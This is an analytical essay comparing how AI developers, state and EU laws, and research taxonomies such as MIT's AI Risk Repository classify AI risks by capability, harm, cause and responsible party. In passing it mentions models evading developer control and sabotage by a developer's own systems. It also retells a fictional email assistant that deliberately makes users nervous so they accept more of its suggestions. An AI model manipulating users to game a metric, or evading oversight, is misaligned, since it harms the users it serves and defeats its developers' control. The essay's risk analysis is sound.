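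Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. Anthropic's position has since changed considerably. It now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not matched their protections. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause but has not committed to one.

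The argument is reasonable for risks that any developer's model could create, since a terrorist refused by one company could turn to another. It is weaker for sabotage by a company's own systems, because a developer that slows down reduces that danger in its own offices whatever its rivals do. In either case, when a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must analyse the risk and publish its reasoning, but it is no longer unconditionally required to meet the recommended level of safety.

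Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that might resist human control. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, which neither OpenAI's Tracked Categories nor Anthropic's thresholds include. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews the safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model.

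### How law took up the approach

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is only a rough stand-in for capability, but a regulator can check it without testing the model for hacking or weapons knowledge.

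The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with EU law. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, and asks them to look for others. The four are weapons that use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and California requirements, uses the same four categories. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through election interference. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

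OpenAI published this second framework in May 2026, when it still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). For cyber offence and CBRN weapons, the upper two of the new framework's three risk tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. Lawmakers therefore adopted a way of sorting that companies were already using, and OpenAI could meet much of the new requirement with its existing thresholds. The exception was manipulation, for which OpenAI had no threshold and still offers no tiers, describing its approach as "exploratory".

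California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by outcome and by what the model does. The outcome is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
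- evading the control of its developer or user

California's SB 53 excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, an exclusion close to OpenAI's "net new" test. Manipulation is not on the law's list. The law also leaves large developers to set their own capability thresholds, which they must describe in a published framework. Two companies can therefore both comply while disagreeing about when a model becomes dangerous, even though the law fixes the definition of catastrophe.

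New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, resulting from a CBRN weapon or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. By the time the governor signed the Act that December, she and the legislature had agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law more closely before it took effect. Both states apply most of their duties only to large developers.

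### A $5 billion cyberattack

OpenAI defines severe harm very differently in two of its documents. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at "thousands" for deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars for financial harm. Even if those terms start at 1,000 deaths and $100 billion, the thresholds are about 20 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for money than those in its Frontier Governance Framework.

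Suppose criminals use an AI model to find an unknown flaw in software that runs container ports. One attack shuts down ports on several continents for weeks and causes $5 billion in losses, but nobody dies.

| Document | Line for people | Line for money | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No |
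| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion of property damage or losses in one incident | Yes |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss in one incident | Only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or evaded control |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No number | No number | Almost certainly not |

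Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and covers the legal definition in separate compliance documents. SB 53 may also exclude the attack because the criminals directed it, so the model acted under human oversight. If the criminals had set a goal and left the model to run the operation alone, the same damage would count under the law.

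The kind of loss matters too. "Economic damage" clearly includes the ports' lost income, but lawyers could dispute whether lost business is damage to property. If only $800 million of the $5 billion counted as property loss, the attack would also fall below the $1 billion threshold.

The gap between OpenAI's two documents matters less for this attack than it appears to in the table. The company uses the higher line to choose which capabilities to track, and cybersecurity is already on its list because the worst attacks could be far more costly than this one. A model that could find the flaw would probably be at the High level, so OpenAI would have to add safeguards before releasing it. Those safeguards should make both a $5 billion attack and a $500 billion attack harder.

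The higher line matters more when a harm has no Tracked Category. If AI-written messages, each tailored to its reader, started a run on a bank and caused $5 billion in losses, this could count as harmful manipulation under the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for this harm, and the losses would be too small to justify creating one.

A single large event also receives more attention than many small ones. If criminals used a model to extort $5 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated attacks, the total would again be $5 billion, but no incident would come near the $1 billion line. The Preparedness Framework does not require the harm to come from a single incident, but the total would still be far below its threshold. Both documents would still treat the model's hacking ability as a risk if it could also cause a larger harm. A harm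 spread over many people or a long time may not be linked to any larger event that would put it on the list.

### The objection to "measurable" and "net new"

Critics object that requiring risks to be measurable favours those that are easy to test. A benchmark can record how many software flaws a model exploits, but it is much harder to test beforehand whether a chatbot will gradually change how a country votes. Critics worry that companies will therefore treat the political risk as less important.

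OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons gives the objection some support. A nuclear attack would easily meet any test of severity, yet in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability from the Tracked Categories to the Research Categories. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also gave a reason unrelated to testing, that an attacker still needs fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons, but nuclear capability no longer has a threshold that can stop a release.

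Capabilities are also hard to measure within the tracked areas. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded in its log of changes to the scaling policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

Anthropic has since revised that threshold twice. Under the current definition, one way to cross it is for AI to plausibly help double the rate of progress, so that one year brings two years' progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall rate unchanged. It admits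 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Companies respond to this uncertainty differently depending on whether a capability is already on the list. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it acted as though the model might have it. When a capability has no good test, as with manipulation, the same uncertainty is part of the reason it has no threshold. A defender of the scheme could fairly answer that a threshold nobody can measure would be useless, because a company would not know when to act. But a company can reduce a risk without a threshold, for example by monitoring how people use its products.

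The "net new" test can cover harms that existed before modern AI, such as fraud or propaganda, if AI makes them far cheaper or more widespread, because OpenAI asks whether the same attacker could have caused the harm at the same scale and cost. The fixed comparison with 2021 also accounts for gradual progress. If OpenAI compared each model only with the best one already available, every small step could look harmless, even after a series of steps had put a dangerous ability within a novice's reach. The severity and immediacy tests probably exclude a larger number of diffuse harms than "net new" does.

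OpenAI has weakened this protection elsewhere in the framework. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival.

The companies mainly reply to both objections that their frameworks were never meant to cover everything. OpenAI points out that its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity line. When it stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, it moved it to its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, and to its research on AI's effects on society.

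OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model responds to users under 18 and how it behaves in simulated mental-health conversations, separately from the Preparedness assessment. These tests show that some harms outside the capability list can be measured, so difficulty of measurement cannot be the only reason for leaving them off.

The reply is weaker on what happens after a bad result. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a model with High biological capability until its safeguards are sufficient. The framework has no equivalent rule for a model that responds badly to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI could still delay releasing such a model, and other policies or laws might require it to.

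## The case for sorting by harm and by cause, as academic repositories do

A scheme that sorts by harm begins with what has happened to people. Suppose a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to hurt himself. Companionship is not among the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, and the model may fall below every capability threshold its developer has set. The main argument for sorting by harm is that a list of harms includes his case whether the company sold the chatbot as a companion or as a homework helper, and whether the model was new or several years old, because the injury is the same.

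Harm-based lists also cover losses spread over many small incidents. In the earlier example of 1,000 separate extortions, none came near California's $1 billion threshold, but a harm-based list would count each one as blackmail. These lists also cover damage that no single product causes, such as a fall in illustrators' pay as publishers switch to generated images. Checking one system's intended use or testing one model's abilities would not reveal that damage.

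Some experts consider such harms nearly as serious as the ones on company lists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to estimate how bad 24 AI risks could become by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new measures. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible damage on a comparable scale. On average, the specialists put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 18% for the concentration of power and wealth, a risk for which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold. These are opinions about an uncertain future, and an economic harm could cause $100 billion in losses much more easily than a weapon could kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the severity levels may not be equivalent across kinds of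 harm.

Anyone who sorts risks by harm also has to decide whose harm counts. This survey's scale had ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but did not cover harm to animals or AI systems. Experts struggled to apply it to the welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks, and the researchers left those ratings out of their main charts.

### Why remedies depend on causes

Preventing a harm often requires knowing its cause as well. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways in which AI can expose confidential information. A model may memorise personal details in its training data and repeat them to a stranger. Employees may accidentally disclose information, as Samsung staff did when they used ChatGPT for help with code. An attacker may extract private records from a model. The victim's loss could be the same in each case,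 but cleaning the training data would not stop employees from leaking information, and training staff would not stop the attacker.

People who work on AI risk have often divided causes into accidents and misuse. In a 2019 essay, the policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a system's failure or a person's misuse of it. They added a structural perspective, which looks at the conditions that made that step likely. If a company releases an unreliable product because a rival is about to launch one, the product's failure is an accident, but the race between the companies is a structural cause.

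Different causes of harm need different measures. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, matches causes to measures from earlier research. Those for intentional misuse include checking customers' identities, detecting malicious use and protecting models from theft, while those for unintentional harm include clearer accountability and investigations into why systems failed. Structural risks often involve many small failures that interact. In a tightly optimised supply chain, for example, a minor disruption could set off a collapse even though each part worked as intended. Chin recommends analysing such systems as a whole and regulating the dependencies between their parts. The paper does not test how well these measures work, but the need to match measures to causes is hard to dispute, since an identity check on customers cannot stop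 a developer from rushing its own release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons belong to the first group, and unreliable systems and loss of control to the second. The third covers effects of widespread adoption, such as labour market changes and weakened human autonomy, so "systemic" has a broader meaning here than in EU law. Three groups are easy for a minister to remember. But the third is defined mainly by its effects on society, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe were also concerned with the pressures that lead developers and states to take risks.

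### How MIT built its repository

MIT's AI Risk Repository sorts the same risks by harm and by cause. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, project lead Peter Slattery worries that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews could "develop collective blind spots". The repository is meant to prevent this by combining existing lists.

In April 2024 the team searched a large database of academic papers and seven preprint servers, which host papers before formal publication, for documents that classify AI risks. The search and later suggestions from experts produced 17,288 unique records. Machine-learning software ranked them by likely relevance, and two researchers read titles and abstracts until 50 in a row were irrelevant. The team already knew of four papers it needed, and the software's first ranking placed one of them several thousand places down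 the queue. The researchers switched to a different model, which found it almost immediately. They screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

The team then copied each risk into a database with a quotation and page number, keeping the original wording as far as possible. It excluded lists limited to one industry, one country or one kind of risk, and anything not in English. The first public version had about 770 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Three updates raised the total to 1,725, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

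The researchers needed two taxonomies because some source lists described how risks arise, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others named particular hazards and harms. They built each taxonomy by trying to fit the collected risks into a well-known classification, changing the categories where they did not fit, and repeating the process until the categories were stable.

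### Seven domains of harm

For its domain taxonomy, the MIT team began with a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Weidinger's list had six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from the way people interact with computers
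- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Many of the risks that did not fit concerned unsafe or unreliable AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. The team widened the six areas and added a seventh, and the seven areas contain 24 subdomains. The percentages in the table are from the April 2025 version, which covered 65 frameworks. The team found no risks it could classify in two of them.

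| Domain | Subdomains | Frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems | 68% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation | 71% |
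| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human autonomy | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competition between developers or states; governance failure; environmental harm | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 75% |

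This taxonomy is the closest thing the field has to a standard list of harms, but several of its entries are conditions that make harm more likely or harder to put right, rather than harms in themselves. Examples are lack of transparency and competition between developers. Slattery and colleagues describe the taxonomy as covering both hazards and harms.

None of the source frameworks mentions all 24 subdomains in the combined list. The median framework mentions eight, and the broadest, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*, covers 19. Unfair discrimination is the most widely mentioned, in 63% of frameworks, followed by loss of privacy in 59%. Only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems and 5% mention multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. Loss of a shared sense of reality appears in 16%, unequal performance across groups in 17% and competitive dynamics in 21%.

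### Entity, intent and timing

The causal taxonomy is based on a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, on how an AI system might become dangerous. Yampolskiy combined two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes: deliberate human action, human mistakes, the environment and the system itself, giving eight paths. For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under deliberate human action after deployment.

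The MIT team replaced the four causes with two questions, one about who or what caused the risk and one about whether the outcome was expected. Under their scheme, harm caused by an AI system can therefore be intentional or unintentional, a distinction that Yampolskiy's single category for the system itself did not make. Of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals, 49% describe an AI system causing harm intentionally, while 64% of those on unfair discrimination describe one doing so unintentionally.

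| Question | Share of classified risks, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Entity: who or what causes the risk? | Human 39%, AI system 41%, other or unclear 20% |
| Intent: is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, other or unclear 31% |
| Timing: when does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other or unclear 25% |

The team could classify 1,390 of the 1,612 risks this way. The most common combination, at 18%, was a human intentionally causing harm after deployment, which is roughly misuse. Another 15% involved an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment, which is roughly an accident. Structural pressure has no category. Competition between AI developers appears in the domain taxonomy instead, and when the team classified those entries by cause, 42% were intentional and 42% unintentional. Both classifications are reasonable,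 because each company intends to move fast but none may want the unsafe industry that results.

The shares are a weaker guide to real causes than they look, because the team classified each risk as its original authors had worded it. A phrase like "the model generates" could make the AI system the cause even if the authors ultimately blamed its developers. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this problem for bias and discrimination, where 70% of entries have AI as the cause. The timing column can also mislead anyone looking for a remedy. A biased CV ranker rejects applicants after deployment, but its developer has the best chance to find the bias earlier, in the training data.

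### A fraud with a cloned voice

Suppose a fraudster takes a short clip from a woman's public videos and pays a website to clone her voice. He rings her father, plays the cloned voice saying she has crashed a car, and persuades him to transfer €8,000.

Sorting by harm is easy here, since MIT's subdomain for fraud includes impersonating a trusted person for money. The cause also seems clear, because most of MIT's entries on fraud attribute it to humans (79%), describe it as intentional (81%) and place it after deployment (93%). The International AI Safety Report's grouping would class it as malicious use. Two companies also contributed to the fraud, but all of these labels concern the fraudster, so a policymaker who read them might conclude that this is a matter for the police.

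| Contributor | Part in the fraud | Likely causal category | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the fraudster) | Cloned the voice and made the call | Human, intentional, after deployment | Fear of prosecution |
| Developer of the voice model | Built a model that copies any voice from a short clip | Human, unintentional, before deployment | Requiring proof that the speaker consents |
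| Platform (the website) | Sold access without checking its customers | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Identity checks and monitoring for suspicious use |

The categories for the two companies are debatable. MIT's taxonomy counts a risk as intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. A developer that released the model knowing some customers would use it to commit fraud might therefore belong in the same category as the fraudster, although it never wanted anyone to lose money.

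Recording all three contributions in one entry would not help much, because the MIT team allows one answer to each question and uses "other" when several apply. An entry covering the whole chain would list "human" for entity and "other" for both intent and timing, which does not distinguish a criminal from a software company. Yet companies carry out most of the measures that Chin lists against misuse, such as customer checks and the detection of malicious activity. The category describes the fraudster but omits the businesses that would apply the most useful remedies.

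The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues placed more responsibility on the companies. They judged who was responsible for addressing each risk, considering obligation, ability and causal influence. For nearly all 24 risks, they rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible, with particularly strong agreement on malicious use. They rated users as at most moderately responsible. These ratings do not fully apply to this case, because the voice model is a specialised product and the experts were probably thinking of ordinary users rather than criminals. Chin notes that some researchers have instead built taxonomies around accountability, which start with who should act.

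### Objections to the lists

The obvious weakness of these lists is that they do not oblige anyone to act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, calls its data "research resources and decision-support tools". The database also does not rank risks by likelihood or severity, so readers who want to act get no guidance on where to start.

The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under weapons, because a person misused it, or under dangerous capabilities, because the model had the ability. AI-generated disinformation could count as misinformation or as malicious use. One researcher on the MIT team usually picks the single most relevant category for each entry, and the team discusses the choice where necessary. These choices can change the results for anyone counting how much attention each harm receives, though they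 matter little to someone browsing the database.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the repository reflects what earlier authors chose to write about. Of the 65 frameworks in the April 2025 version, 18 had a corresponding author in the United States and 11 had one in the United Kingdom. Only eight defined risk explicitly, and 25 did not describe their method in detail. Apart from a few exceptions such as Google DeepMind, the leading AI companies had published no framework that met the repository's criteria.

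Some risks that rarely appear in the repository are serious concerns among experts. Competitive dynamics make up only 1% of the entries, but the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated their likely severity at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of a shared sense of reality also accounts for 1% of the entries, yet 21.6% of the experts named it among their top three concerns.

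Fraud shows a similar gap when the repository is compared with reported incidents. In a snapshot from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors were behind 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, and 329 of those involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. That is about 27% of all reported incidents, compared with 5% of the risks in the repository. Incident reports have their own bias, though, because people who lose money to a scam usually find out, while a job applicant rejected by biased software may never know there was anything to report.

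None of this makes the repository wrong as a catalogue, and Slattery and colleagues say that it does not rank risks by importance. But readers may mistake the number of entries on a subject for a measure of its importance, when it mainly measures how often researchers have written about it.

### Use as a yardstick

Defenders reply that these lists are most useful for judging schemes that do create duties. Omissions from a law or company policy are hard to spot by reading it alone, but comparing it with a list that other people compiled for another purpose makes them visible.

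The three Tracked Categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework all fit within two of MIT's 24 subdomains. One covers cyberattacks and weapons, and the other covers dangerous capabilities, including AI development. Critics can use this comparison to ask about the harms in the other 22, and OpenAI can then explain which of its other policies deal with each one. The comparison does not show that OpenAI should set thresholds for those 22, because some of them, such as governance failure, are not properties of a model that a developer could test for.

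Researchers already use the taxonomy for comparisons of this kind. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers more than 1,000 governance documents. A survey by Saeri and colleagues uses the same 24 subdomains and supplies the ratings of severity and responsibility that the MIT database lacks. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows how using several taxonomies together can make the overlaps less of a problem. The database applies MIT's categories to reports of real harm involving AI, alongside a second taxonomy for types of harm and a third for technical causes, so an analyst does not have to choose one classification for every purpose.

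A rule can match a subdomain and still cover only part of it. The AI Act addresses unfair discrimination in hiring, so it would pass a test based only on whether a law mentions discrimination. That test would not detect that lawmakers left tools for assessing public permits and licences off the high-risk list, despite warning about their bias. An auditor would need to check which uses the law covers and whether anyone has an enforceable duty.

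The repository also shares the gaps in its sources. If no earlier author described a harm, comparing the law with the repository will not show that the law omits it. The MIT team's first taxonomy had 23 subdomains, and the team added a 24th, multi-agent risks, while adding newer frameworks, including one from 2025 devoted to them. Until then, a government could have checked its laws against the whole list without noticing that they left out multi-agent risks.

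## The case for sorting by who is responsible

MIT's repository can help a government find harms that its laws omit, but it does not identify who should prevent them. A scheme that sorts by responsible party starts with the companies, agencies or people whose conduct creates a risk and gives each of them duties. The main argument for this is that only a person or organisation can obey a rule, pay a fine or open its records to an inspector, so a risk is governed only when someone has to answer for it. For example, the age-discrimination law in the Workday case can apply to software its drafters never foresaw because employers owe the duty whatever tools they use.

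### Critch and Russell's decision tree

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) used up to five yes-or-no questions about whoever created an AI technology to classify harms that affect a whole society or a very large number of people.

The first question in the tree is whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the AI. If no such group exists, the harm belongs to the first type, diffusion of responsibility. If a group is accountable but did not expect the AI to have a major impact on society, the harm belongs to the second type, "bigger than expected", which includes leaks from a laboratory. If the group expected a major impact but not a substantial risk, the harm is "worse than expected", as when a popular product turns out to cause problems.

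The last two questions concern creators who saw the danger. If they did not intend to hurt anyone but accepted the harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence, the type is willful indifference. If they did intend harm, the type is state weaponization when they were acting for a state and criminal weaponization otherwise.

Critch and Russell took the method from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Because each question has only two answers, every large-scale harm fits somewhere. Yampolskiy's scheme, the starting point for MIT's causal taxonomy, assumes that an AI system's creators share one intention, so it leaves out harm from several systems built for different purposes. Critch and Russell accept that completeness is not enough, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is prime would also cover every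 harm.

The paper's types are useful because they point to different remedies. In one of its fictional examples, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when they feel nervous about offending people, so it makes them nervous. The company meant well and could have noticed the problem by asking users how they felt about their email. In another story, staff warn that their company's product may be harming users, but managers keep putting off changes to a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing because the system is too opaque to analyse and no rule requires it to be more transparent. Asking users how they feel would achieve little at the second company, which needs pressure from a regulator.

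The tree is hard to apply because telling these two companies apart requires knowing what their managers expected. Courts can sometimes establish that from emails and testimony, but usually only after the harm. A company that never studies its risks could also claim that it expected none. The tree's questions are also only about creators. If thousands of fraudsters used the voice-cloning website described earlier, the tree would classify the harm by what the model's developer expected. That would direct attention to a company that MIT's causal labels left out, but not to the website that sold access without checking its customers.

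### Regulating the company

The tree classifies harms but creates no duties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose legal duties triggered by characteristics of the company. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are building frontier AI.

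Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their model. A drug maker's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so many financial rules apply to the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because their products change constantly and depend on continuing security and monitoring.

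Much of their case rests on problems with regulating models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Models like o1-mini also perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question, which a threshold based on training does not include. Even training computation is hard to measure, because a regulator has to decide whether to include failed runs and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

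A trigger based on dangerous capabilities has a different flaw. If discovering a capability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a partial counterexample, since the company kept testing for a rating that restricted its own work, but it did so under a rule it had written itself. A statute with penalties would give a less careful developer a stronger reason to avoid the tests.

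Rules for companies can also cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. Reporting is also simpler, because a developer no longer has to know when a modified model counts as a new one, as it does under a model-based law. A company-based law could require regular reports on any dangerous abilities the company has found in anything it is training, storing or using.

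Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. They could range from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear plants. One way to enforce them is through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes binding rules under a government agency's supervision. A proposal on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, would bind all frontier developers to such a body's rules and let them appeal to the agency and then to federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body, and the proposal relies on careful governance design to prevent that.

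### Thresholds and roles in current law

US states select companies by computing power and revenue. Under California's SB 53, a developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a large frontier developer. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but only the large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

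New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also singles out large frontier developers. It is the first state law to require them to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

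These laws are hybrids because they select companies partly by a property of the model, but many of their duties concern how the company behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered this kind of design a sensible intermediate step. The compute test also spares small firms. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford.

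The figures may become outdated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow progress by tracking chips and energy when developers improved models mainly by scaling up their initial training. That becomes harder as progress comes from other methods. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

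The penalties are small for companies of this size. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the three state laws cap liability for incidents at $1 million to $3 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company above the $500 million line. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could have cost about $30 million. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft might also have overridden the state laws.

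The EU's AI Act assigns duties by a party's role in the supply chain, regardless of the party's size. The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then supply the information the new provider needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Duties can therefore move to whichever firm made the decisive change, which size thresholds do not account for.

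Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including giving technical information to firms that build on their models. The Act waives that duty for openly released models, unless they pose systemic risk. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a model provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification.

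### Liability in the SAFE AI Act and other bills

The state laws mainly require companies to publish and report, and they give victims no new right to compensation. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass-casualty or very costly harms, and would have let the state's attorney general seek damages. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 dropped liability provisions before becoming law. The omission matters because liability gives a company's other duties consequences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which also describes liability as the hardest part of such a regime to pin down.

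The SAFE AI Act would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer presumably could not defend itself by showing that it didn't intend the behavior. On 4 December 2026 the Act was still a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

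The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but not liability to victims. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said they were still seeking comments on the text, so the liability rule could change before they introduce the bill.

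Other drafts divide responsibility differently. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) has separate sections on developer and deployer liability.

Naming the responsible party can also excuse it. The Illinois bill *SB3444* would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The state Senate sent the bill back to committee in May 2026.

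### A chatbot that three firms built and sold

Suppose a large laboratory publishes the weights of a model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and change it. The laboratory used 4 × 10^25 operations to train this model, its largest, and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. A firm with 12 employees then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a small set of fitness conversations and sells the result as a diet coach. A gym chain puts the coach in its app. A member with diabetes follows the coach's fasting plan and ends up in hospital.

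The table applies each rule as though all three firms operated where it has effect.

| Rule | Laboratory | Fine-tuning firm | Gym chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks | Must make sure members know they are talking to AI | Must support its staff's AI literacy |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No duty, as the model is below 10^26 operations | No duty | No duty |
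| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered, as it spends more than $1 billion | Not covered | Not covered |
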